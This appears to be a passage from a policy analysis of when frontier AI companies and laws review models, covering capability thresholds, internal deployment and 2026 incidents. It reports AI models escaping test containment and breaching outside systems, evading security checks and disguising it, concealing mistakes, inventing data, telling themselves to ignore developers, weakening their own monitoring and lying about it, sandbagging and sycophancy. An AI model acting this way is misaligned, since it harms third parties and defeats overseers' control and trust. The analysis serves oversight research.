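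Anthropic has moved in the other direction, from fixed rules towards published arguments. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, reasoning that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

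Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every released model, but it covers an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either by sabotaging important work or by automating research. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this test automatically. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision.

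Google DeepMind organises its policy around "critical capability levels", the abilities it considers most dangerous. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in September 2025 the company began requiring a safety case review for models that reach certain levels, both before release and before a large internal rollout. A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough. A later version of the policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April, and the company also added "tracked capability levels" in some fields. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, describes the policy as improved but still reliant on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

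METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve companies, including Meta and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of the twelve compare test results with capability thresholds. Meta's February 2025 policy was to withhold a model that posed a high risk and to stop developing one that posed a critical risk, unless it could reduce the danger. xAI's August 2025 policy included limits on what a finished system did. Before deployment, for example, the system had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. This tests the safeguards, so a model could pass while still having the dangerous knowledge.

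### Are these gates benefit-first?

The test for a benefit-first system is whether a dangerous but worthless candidate would escape safety review, and the four triggers give different answers.

| Trigger | Would a dangerous model with no commercial value get a review? | Models likely to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Yes, if the tests detect the dangerous ability | Models that hide or underuse an ability, or are dangerous for another reason |
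| Training compute | Yes, if training was large enough | Small, specialised or efficiently trained models |
| Internal deployment | Only if staff put it to use | Models still in training, and abandoned ones |
| Release | No | Everything the company keeps to itself |

A capability threshold is closer to a danger screen than a benefit screen. The models that reach it resemble the candidates in the favourable version of the thousand-candidate example, where the more useful candidates were also more dangerous. The companies have improved on that version by testing for dangerous abilities directly, so a model that is excellent at biology but bad at writing emails would still trigger a review.

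The decision to release a model comes closest to a benefit screen, since companies generally release the models they expect customers to want. But a company may withhold a model because it is especially valuable for the company's own research, or because it is too dangerous to sell. A rule that applies only at release would then miss a model that is more valuable and more dangerous than anything on sale.

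A model's capability is a better guide to its risk of misuse than to its risk of misalignment, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Suppose a training run produces a model that has learned to cheat, for example by altering the tests meant to check its code. That model is less useful as a product and possibly more dangerous. Researchers might drop it in favour of an honest version with similar test scores, and a review of the honest version would reveal little about what the dropped one could have done during training. With misalignment, danger can rise as value falls, and that is when an institution learns least from the candidates it keeps.

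日本時事新聞 reports that before staff can use a model outside OpenAI's isolated research systems, the company now tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. These tests cover more than ability, but the model will already have acted many times in training before it reaches them.

Managers also screen informally for benefit long before any of these gates, when they decide which models to train and which runs get more computing power. By the time a model reaches a High threshold, the company may have spent heavily on it and promised it to customers. Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports whether the benefits justify the risks, so it formally weighs the two together. But Anthropic also chose the project, measured the risks and will earn the money, so its safety officer may face the pressure that Berrick found in companies with similar procedures.

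### Models below or outside the thresholds

A threshold only works if the test shows what a model can do. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 10% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will usually see it fail, but an attacker who lets it try 20 times, and can tell when it has succeeded, has an 88% chance of getting the task done.

Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as giving it several attempts or letting it reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk of having seriously underestimated the model was low. OpenAI's governance framework treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability. OpenAI has also sometimes applied the rules for a higher threshold because it could not rule out that a model had reached that threshold.

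It is becoming harder to rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that reaching such a conclusion confidently required more subjective judgement than it would like. A capable model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI's 2025 policy lists sandbagging as a subject for research but sets no threshold for it that would trigger safeguards.

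Other models go without a published safety review because of how a company classifies them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the document in which a company publishes a model's safety results. It explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The next day, in its updated framework, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI may still have tested GPT-4.1 for safety, and a model weaker than one already on sale often adds little risk. But outsiders could not check whether that reasoning applied to GPT-4.1, because OpenAI had made the classification itself.

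Narrow biological tools can fall outside both the company policies and the laws. California's law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm. ESM3, a protein-design model with a mostly beneficial purpose, took about 10²⁴, a hundredth of the Californian figure, and is not general-purpose. A model trained on biological sequences can be far better at one dangerous task than a chatbot trained with a hundred times as much computing power, although low compute is some evidence of limited ability.

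Compute thresholds also weaken as training becomes more efficient. One example in Anthropic's policy assumes a threefold improvement in efficiency. If that happened every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today could be matched in two years with a ninth as many, about 1.1 × 10²⁵. The new model would be well under the Californian threshold and barely over the European one. Lowering the thresholds would cover many more companies, most of them harmless. Compute works best as a simple first filter, with tests of ability for models that fall just below it.

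Abandoned and intermediate versions of AI models are the closest equivalent to screened-out candidates. A company may save dozens of versions during training and thoroughly test only the ones it intends to use. Most of the others are weaker, so leaving them untested often loses little information. But in July 2026, a model that OpenAI did not plan to release did the most to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

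### The weeks before release

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release was not enough. Cars are crash-tested before sale because most of the danger begins when people drive them, but an AI model can endanger outsiders while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue an unintended goal, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to another computer. A model could pursue such a goal even during training.

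Stopping work on a model does not end the risk of theft. If staff stop using a model, they can no longer misuse it, but a thief can still take its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from a poorly protected server. The company can delete or protect the weights, but only if it first recognises the need to.

METR considered testing before release necessary. It also wanted companies to test at least before widespread internal use, forecast dangerous abilities before training, monitor models inside the company, and tell the public how they make these decisions.

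Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities to find and exploit security flaws, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. If a company took two weeks from the start of internal use to decide that such a model's risks greatly exceeded those of earlier models, it would then have 30 days under Anthropic's current policy to publish an analysis, which would be due on day 44. An announcement after exactly six weeks would come on day 42, two days before the deadline.

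The deadline is for publication, so staff may have examined the model much earlier. But the policy lets internal use begin before outsiders can read the argument for it. In its next risk report, Anthropic must also consider whether its decisions to deploy models internally between reports still seem reasonable, which can improve later decisions but can't undo any damage already done.

The companies have come to accept much of METR's argument. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. The company had preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level while still in development, and it applied its strictest security to work on that model. A month later, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI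 training*. It now believes that it and other companies should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so this is not yet a firm requirement.

It makes sense to let staff use a model before its final review, because internal use gives reviewers some of their best evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary work. OpenAI uses that evidence when deciding on release. Internal use also limits exposure to a few hundred employees, whom the company can monitor.

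Employees often give a model much more access than customers do. At the internal stage, OpenAI's models can reach the internet, the staff's chat system, the company's source code and its computing infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. It therefore makes sense to have a short review before internal use and a fuller one before release, with few permissions at first and more as evidence accumulates. OpenAI's three stages come close to this, but they will work only if reviewers can actually stop a model from moving on. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 framework, doubts how firm such promises are. It welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objects that the framework does not specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

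### How far the laws cover internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines three laws and a federal bill and finds three recurring gaps: coverage of internal models is unclear, assessments go out of date as models change, and regulators do not know what companies have. The table shows the main duties in each case.

| Law or bill | Duty that begins with release | Duty that can cover internal use |
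|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Detailed report on the model | General description of safety procedures; reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Public report on the model | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Public report on the model | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months; incident reports within 72 hours |
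| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025 bill) | No release without compliance | Code, data and model weights if the government asks for them |

The two state laws are the most explicit about internal use. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from their own use of a model, including the risk that the model evades human oversight. Developers must also review those assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company.

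Neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to how many employees use the model, how long they have used it, how many tasks they give it or how much they rely on the results. A company might describe running ten copies of a model with access to all its code as limited use, though this could be far riskier than a thousand employees using the model to draft emails. A definition based on access would be more useful than one based on the number of users.

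In April 2026, researchers proposed a common standard for companies' risk reports. A company would write a report whenever it put a much more capable or riskier model into internal use. The report would cover misbehaviour by the model and misuse by insiders. For each, it would examine means (what the model or employee could do), motive (why they might do it) and opportunity (whether the company's controls would give them the chance). This is better than a capability score alone, because a model with modest abilities and wide access can be more dangerous than a highly capable one on an isolated computer.

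The 2025 federal bill would require every developer of a sufficiently advanced system to take part in a government evaluation programme, even if the developer never released the system. But the bill's main penalty is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving access to someone outside the developer. A company that never released its model would therefore face little penalty for refusing to take part.

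### The European research exemption

The EU AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", so it can cover internal systems. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service, as well as systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think the scientific research exemption is narrow and should cover, for example, a model built to study how AI deception works, but not one that helps engineers develop the next commercial product.

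The Act's rules for general-purpose models are less clear, because they apply when a company places a model on the market and do not mention putting one into service. Kwon and Casper rely on recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most internal models would then be covered, since companies have to connect them to tools and data before staff can use them.

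That argument is reasonable but not secure. A recital helps judges interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself, and parts of this one are hard to reconcile. It exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights, yet it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. It then excludes models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market.

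The dispute became practical in 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of tests and into other organisations' systems. In October, The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought the Act did not cover such testing because of the research exemption. Their argument has a sound basis in the text, because the exemption depends on the stage a model has reached and still applies when a test goes wrong.

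The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Regulators could argue that an agent that breaks into a real company's computers is acting in the real world, but an escape from a closed test hardly fits that definition. They have a better argument if staff were already using the same model for ordinary work, because the company had then arguably put it into service and could no longer call everything research.

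No court has ruled on whether the exemption covers accidents in testing. If it does, the Act is weakest when models have the fewest safeguards. Other laws, including those on hacking and data protection, would still apply, but they mostly deal with damage after it has happened.

The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the Act, partly fills the gap. Signatories promise to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including development. But they set their own risk levels and decide how much risk is acceptable. A company can therefore treat its own offices as a low-risk setting and use weaker safeguards there. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, though the Act still applies to it.

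### Updates that seem too small to review

Most safety reviews cover one version of a model, but internal models can change every day. Engineers train them further on company data, connect them to new tools and link them to other models. Each change may be minor, and the company usually decides whether it is large enough to need a new assessment.

Suppose a company reviews a model again only when its test score has risen by more than 5%, and the score rises by 2% every week. If the company compares each version with the previous week's, it never triggers a review, even though after 12 weeks the model scores 27% higher than the version that reviewers saw. Comparing each version with the last one reviewed would trigger a review in the third week and require no extra tests.

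For its European model reports, OpenAI's governance framework measures change from the last report update, which is the better baseline. At least every six months, the company considers whether its most capable models have changed materially since that update. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed. It considers a report update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This avoids paperwork about a model that is about to be replaced, but the older model may stay in use for much longer than a month.

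Giving an AI system more tools can matter as much to its safety as making it more capable. The European Code's reasons for updating a report include access to additional tools and more computing power during use. If a hospital's triage tool gained permission to order drugs, most people would want a new review even if the software had not changed. They would also want one if a company let its model start training runs without asking a person.

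Internal deployment may also have no clear starting point. A researcher might try a model on one task, a few colleagues copy the idea, and a month later a whole department depends on it. Kwon and Casper point out that a gate before deployment works only if deployment is a distinct event. OpenAI creates such an event artificially by requiring a review before a model can move from isolated research systems to ordinary staff use, with access to the company's real systems.

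### What a regulator can find out

When a company releases a model, customers complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it. A model used only inside the company generates no such information. A regulator normally establishes that a law applies to a company before demanding documents. Kwon and Casper explain that for internal AI, the facts that would show whether the law applies are often in the documents the regulator can't yet demand.

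The 2025 federal bill would let the Department of Energy ask for a model's code, training data and weights, which is much more than the state laws allow, but officials would first have to know that the model existed. New York's law helps by requiring large developers to register and to renew every two years, which gives officials a list of companies but not of the models those companies use.

The state laws give officials regular information only through summaries that the companies write. Officials do not automatically receive the underlying test data, and neither law sets up an independent check. California's law protects certain employees who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. These employees can report something a summary leaves out, but only if they notice the problem and accept some risk to their careers.

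In Europe, detailed reports also begin when a company places a model on the market. For an internal model, regulators mainly get the company's general description of its procedures, and a report if something goes seriously wrong. American drug regulators, by contrast, see toxicity results even for drugs a company may never sell.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three newer federal proposals, none of them law, that differ in how much of this they would change. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so the main check would still come at release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a federal regulator but set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see unannounced models. It would address the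 information problem most directly, but it was still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

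## What went wrong before or at the gate in 2025 and 2026?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed its safety checks because none of them looked for the update's main fault. The best-documented failures of 2026 happened earlier, during training, testing or internal use. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and review into training. It also argues, correctly, that limited use reveals problems no earlier test can find. But whether limited use is safe depends on how quickly someone notices a failure and whether anyone can undo the damage.

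### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April. It made the model more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

OpenAI had reviewed the update in several steps. It ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality and had experienced staff talk to the model. Some safety tests could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do, along with sensitive subjects such as suicide. Tests for deception and invented facts mainly tracked progress. After the safety checks, a small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions of a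 product.

None of these tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The automated results looked good, and the trial users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they could not point to a failed test. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' unease and released the update.

The safety checks came before the user trial, so this was not strictly benefit-first screening. The problem arose at the final decision, when decision-makers gave evidence of benefit more weight than a doubt about harm. The good results may have made the risk feel smaller, as the affect heuristic predicts, or the decision-makers may have trusted numbers more than hunches. OpenAI's account fits either explanation.

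The numbers were poor evidence on this doubt because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the model more agreeable, and the trial then measured success partly by the same kind of rating. Suppose 1,000 people try an update. A hundred enjoy the extra praise and rate it higher, and five follow the model's encouragement to do something reckless. The average rating goes up, and those five may be among the people who rated the update higher.

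OpenAI also thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together made the model sycophantic. Reviewers who checked each change separately might therefore have found nothing wrong.

Staff watched early use over the next two days, and by Sunday the problem that the small trial had missed was clear. By then the update had reached everyone. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

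The company then added tests for sycophancy. It also made behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial went well. But testers still have to notice the right problem, and in April some of the expert testers were more worried about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy.

### A model that kept trying

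In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described failures in a model the company had built to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Existing tests had missed the failures, which appeared during limited, monitored use inside the company. The model often looked for a way around a security restriction that blocked it, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

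One failure happened when a model was given an internal exercise in training a small language model efficiently. Staff told it to post its results only on the company's chat system, but the exercise's public rules called for posting on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour getting past a restriction on outside access, then followed the public rules. On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and disguised the attempt from a security check, though it told the user what it was doing.

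OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly, but other entrants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. The post did little harm, since it contained only a useful training method. Closing it would have been just as ineffective if it had contained something dangerous.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, because a series of acceptable steps can still produce an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion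 in the following weeks.

### When a safety test does the damage

The most serious incident of 2026 happened in early July, during a safety test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full risk. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, report that the models gained access to a limited amount of private data.

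An outage seems to have drawn attention to the problem. 日本時事新聞 reports that an internal service the models had been misusing became unstable and stopped on 4 July. The next day, staff began treating the matter as a security incident. OpenAI later investigated with the security company CrowdStrike, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own findings.

A release gate would not have helped, because OpenAI did not plan to release the unmonitored research model that did the most damage. A better review before the test might have helped if it had covered how much damage the test itself could do.

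There were other such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reported at least three occasions in three weeks when OpenAI's agents escaped from tests with deliberately lowered safeguards. In a UK AI Security Institute test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and its cyber safeguards were turned off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no resulting harm.

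Testers have a good reason to lower a model's safeguards. If they leave them on, they may learn only that the safeguards work, and someone who stole the model could remove them. But to contain a test properly, testers need some idea of what the model can do, which is what they are running the test to find out. A cautious company would assume that a new model is clearly stronger than the last one it measured, build containment for a model that strong, and start with the least dangerous tests.

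The case for reviewing everything is also more complicated when the test itself can do harm. In the first thousand-candidate example, suppose that testing a hazardous candidate does *S* units of harm. Reviewing safety first tests all 100 hazardous candidates and does 100*S* units of harm. Screening for benefit first reduces that to 20 candidates and 20*S* units, so dropping useless candidates beforehand prevents more harm when the test is more dangerous.

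That reasoning works for a chemical compound that stays in a freezer if nobody tests it, but less well for AI models that are already running. A model in training can misbehave whether or not anyone is measuring its abilities.

### Breaches that came to light months later

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". 日本時事新聞 mentions what may be the same case, in which a model still in training took data from a government statistics site without authorisation. If so, the breach came before most pre-release checks.

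For three months, the people responsible for the portal had no reason to look for a weakness that an AI agent had already found, and someone else could have exploited it in that time.

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. Several happened during training. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. Models also exchanged messages between parts of training that were supposed to be separate. An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions into its own notes, including directions to ignore its developers. OpenAI found 27 affected notes. In other cases, models uploaded files to public websites without asking, once despite an instruction to use only local files.

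OpenAI blamed the incidents on weak security controls and on models that had improved faster than it expected. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic precautions could have prevented many of them. That is plausible for the uploads, since a training system with no route to the internet can't send files there, but less plausible for the invented data, which a model can produce on an isolated computer.

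Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped test environments. The two figures may count different things. Neither shows that OpenAI's models are worse than its competitors', because a company that looks for misbehaviour and publishes what it finds will have a longer list than one that doesn't.

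OpenAI now lets any employee propose an incident for disclosure. It aims to publish simple cases within six working days and those that need a short investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve outside organisations, take longer, so the public may wait longest to hear about breaches like the one in Australia. However, guidelines OpenAI issued later in September require it to tell affected organisations as soon as possible.

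### The August pause

OpenAI began moving its checks earlier as soon as it discovered the Hugging Face incident. It stopped running frontier models on research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 7 August it announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber ability and that it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were ready. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this may have been the first time a frontier AI company committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

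On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while researchers studied smaller ones. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level.

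The policy therefore had some effect on a valuable model before release, when stopping work was expensive. This is evidence against the idea that a company will always find a reason to carry on. It is weaker evidence about what a longer pause would require. OpenAI also decided for itself when the work was safe enough to resume.

The company also widened its monitoring, which had focused on frontier models in internal use and on frontier reinforcement learning. It considered these the riskiest work and had not monitored every training run or other activity in which models used tools. From August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the rule covered every use of tools.

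Automated detectors check a model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. If those systems find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Monitoring's share of the company's total computing power is smaller. If the monitored models used 40% of the total, for example, monitoring would use another 8%. The amount is still substantial, since a year of monitoring uses about as much computing power as running the monitored models for ten weeks.

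On 20 September, soon after the new system was in place, a model in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they missed it by about two hours. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

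Detection was much better than in July, when the warning seems to have come from a broken service, but the human decision was slow. EconoTimes reports that by November OpenAI's system automatically paused work if a research model reached the internet, and could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The automatic pause matters more, because a fast shutdown helps little while people are still deciding whether to order it.

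A model may interfere with its own monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that in two cases agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring, and that one of them falsely denied it.

### From pauses to regular review

The safety documents that OpenAI called for in late September would make review a routine part of training, unlike a pause after an accident, which is an emergency measure. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the details. Each document covers how the training shapes the model's behaviour, how well the model is contained, and how staff monitor it. Someone outside the training team then looks for flaws in the document's argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply.

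Senior research and safety leaders and the chief scientist review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and a newly discovered flaw that undermines the safety argument triggers a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still implementing these rules when it published them.

People ask fewer questions when they think colleagues have already done the work, a problem the FDA's panels may also have had. The dissenting report addresses this by making someone responsible for finding objections. The vetoes also give the reviewers more than an advisory role. But the people who hold them run the company's research as well as its safety work, so the vetoes are only as independent as those people are.

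OpenAI's three-stage scheme, published in November, relies on different safeguards at each stage, as 日本時事新聞 explains. The last column of the table shows where the earlier failures fall in the scheme.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections | Failures at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests on isolated systems | Containment and monitoring | The Hugging Face incident; the September internet access |
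| Internal deployment | Staff use it for ordinary work | Training in good behaviour, filters, monitoring | The long-running model |
| External deployment | Customers and the public use it | Training in good behaviour, filters, later investigation | The GPT-4o update |

OpenAI relies mainly on containment during research because it thinks nobody can yet count on a model's good behaviour to prevent harm at that stage. The models have not finished their safety training. Researchers may also run them on a larger scale than any customer would, such as OpenAI's example of 10,000 agents working together on a famous maths problem. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

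The reviews between stages control when a model gets more access, while the September documents cover what it does during the research stage. OpenAI needs both because the Hugging Face models never left the research stage.

The gates have also stopped some models from being released. In late September OpenAI withheld a new model because of concerns about whether it stayed within the limits of its tasks and reported accurately on what it had done. The company later named GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it had held back to meet its safety standards. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said nobody would debate whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision but wanted independent oversight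 of how companies make such choices.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR, that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

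### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which had weakened its promise to pause six months earlier, did not follow OpenAI in pausing training that August. It said its guardrails prevented the kinds of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Like OpenAI, it was slowing some releases and giving some models to selected partners first. It was also working on new tests for the latest cyber abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports.

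If Anthropic's guardrails work as well as it says, a pause would have delayed it for little gain. But testers sometimes have to turn the guardrails off, so Anthropic would still need strong containment during tests, even if its models behaved well in ordinary use.

Google DeepMind already required a safety case review before some large internal rollouts. Such a review could catch a problem like the long-running model's if the reviewers thought to test for it, but it comes too late for misbehaviour during training.

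Axios reports that all the frontier AI companies signed a joint letter about "pacing" the technology, which could ease Anthropic's earlier worry about stopping alone. But signing a letter does not stop a particular training run, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has stopped developing new models.

### Does limited use reveal what tests cannot?

OpenAI concludes from its long-running model that test conditions never quite match real ones. It says a company should therefore use what it calls iterative deployment, which means testing a model first, then letting a few people use it under close monitoring, and being ready to withdraw it. The company can then turn each failure into a new test before giving more people access.

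Limited use is more likely than testing to expose rare failures. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 long sessions. A set of 200 test sessions has only an 18% chance of including a failure. If 300 employees each start ten sessions on the first day, the model will misbehave about three times.

The benefit depends on someone noticing the failures. If monitors catch a share *d* of failures, on average 1/*d* failures will have happened by the time they catch the first. That is two failures if monitors catch half, and 20 if they catch one in 20. Making failures rarer delays the first discovery but does not change these averages.

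Limited use is therefore a good way to find faults only if monitors usually catch them and each one does little damage. Even one case of a model stealing data or helping make a weapon may be too many, so those risks need stronger containment and more testing beforehand, even if the tests are imperfect.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, gave OpenAI credit for withdrawing the long-running model and describing its failures candidly, but he objected to the repair. He argues that iterative deployment can work if a company uses each failure to find the underlying problem, but that repeatedly patching individual failures causes trouble later. OpenAI reported that its new safeguards caught more of the model's attempts to break the rules. It did not report that the model no longer tended to make such attempts, or even that it made far fewer.

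The criticism is largely fair, though OpenAI also changed the model's training and found that the model followed its instructions through longer sessions. OpenAI has not shown that the improvement extends to new situations. Barez makes the same point about the model OpenAI withheld in September. A model can get better at the tests where a problem appeared and still have the problem. A company could check for this by leaving some kinds of failure out of the training and seeing whether they also become rarer.

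The failures that come to light can also be falsely reassuring. The long-running model told its user that it was evading a security check, but as Mowshowitz points out, nobody would learn of an escape that a model kept quiet about. A company that judges its monitors only by the misbehaviour it knows of makes the partial verification mistake. It would get a better estimate of how well they work by secretly planting misbehaviour and counting how much of it they find.

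Small trials may also miss what happens at a large scale. Baronchelli's research found that testing AI agents one at a time does not always predict how they behave in groups, and that group size can change the result. A few hundred employees with one agent each may learn little about how 10,000 agents behave when working together.

OpenAI is right that testing cannot be finished before anyone uses a model, and it does not propose to replace tests with use. But its argument is strongest when the people exposed to a failure have agreed to the trial and can stop it. Unlike OpenAI's employees, Hugging Face and the Australian government could neither agree to the trial nor stop it, and Australian officials did not know for three months that anything had happened.

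## Which other orders have been tried, and what do they cost?

Institutions have several ways to recover what benefit-first screening leaves out, but each recovers only part of it. The best-studied is hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second. This makes reviewers disagree more often, though how much it improves their accuracy is less clear. A short hazard check on every candidate takes little effort, as does adding a clause that makes promises conditional on the review. Full risk reviews are slow, as the record of American chemical law shows. Outside assessors started working inside AI companies only in 2026, and on narrow terms.

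| Design | What it repairs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risk without counting cost | Pressure to find a valuable thing safe | Slow, and the answer may not fit the decision |
| Harm first, public interest afterwards | Harm accepted before anyone looks for an alternative | Useful projects stall over small doubts |
| One joint weighing | A pass mark that hides the size of the benefit | Reviewers' impressions of risk and benefit can mix |
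| Hide the first verdict | One reviewer's influence on the next | More disagreements to settle |
| Short hazard check on everything | Dangerous candidates that nobody looked at | False alarms, and false comfort from a clean form |
| Random audit of rejected candidates | Ignorance of how dangerous they are | Reviews of things nobody plans to use |
| Conditional promises | Commitment before the review | Partners charge for the uncertainty |
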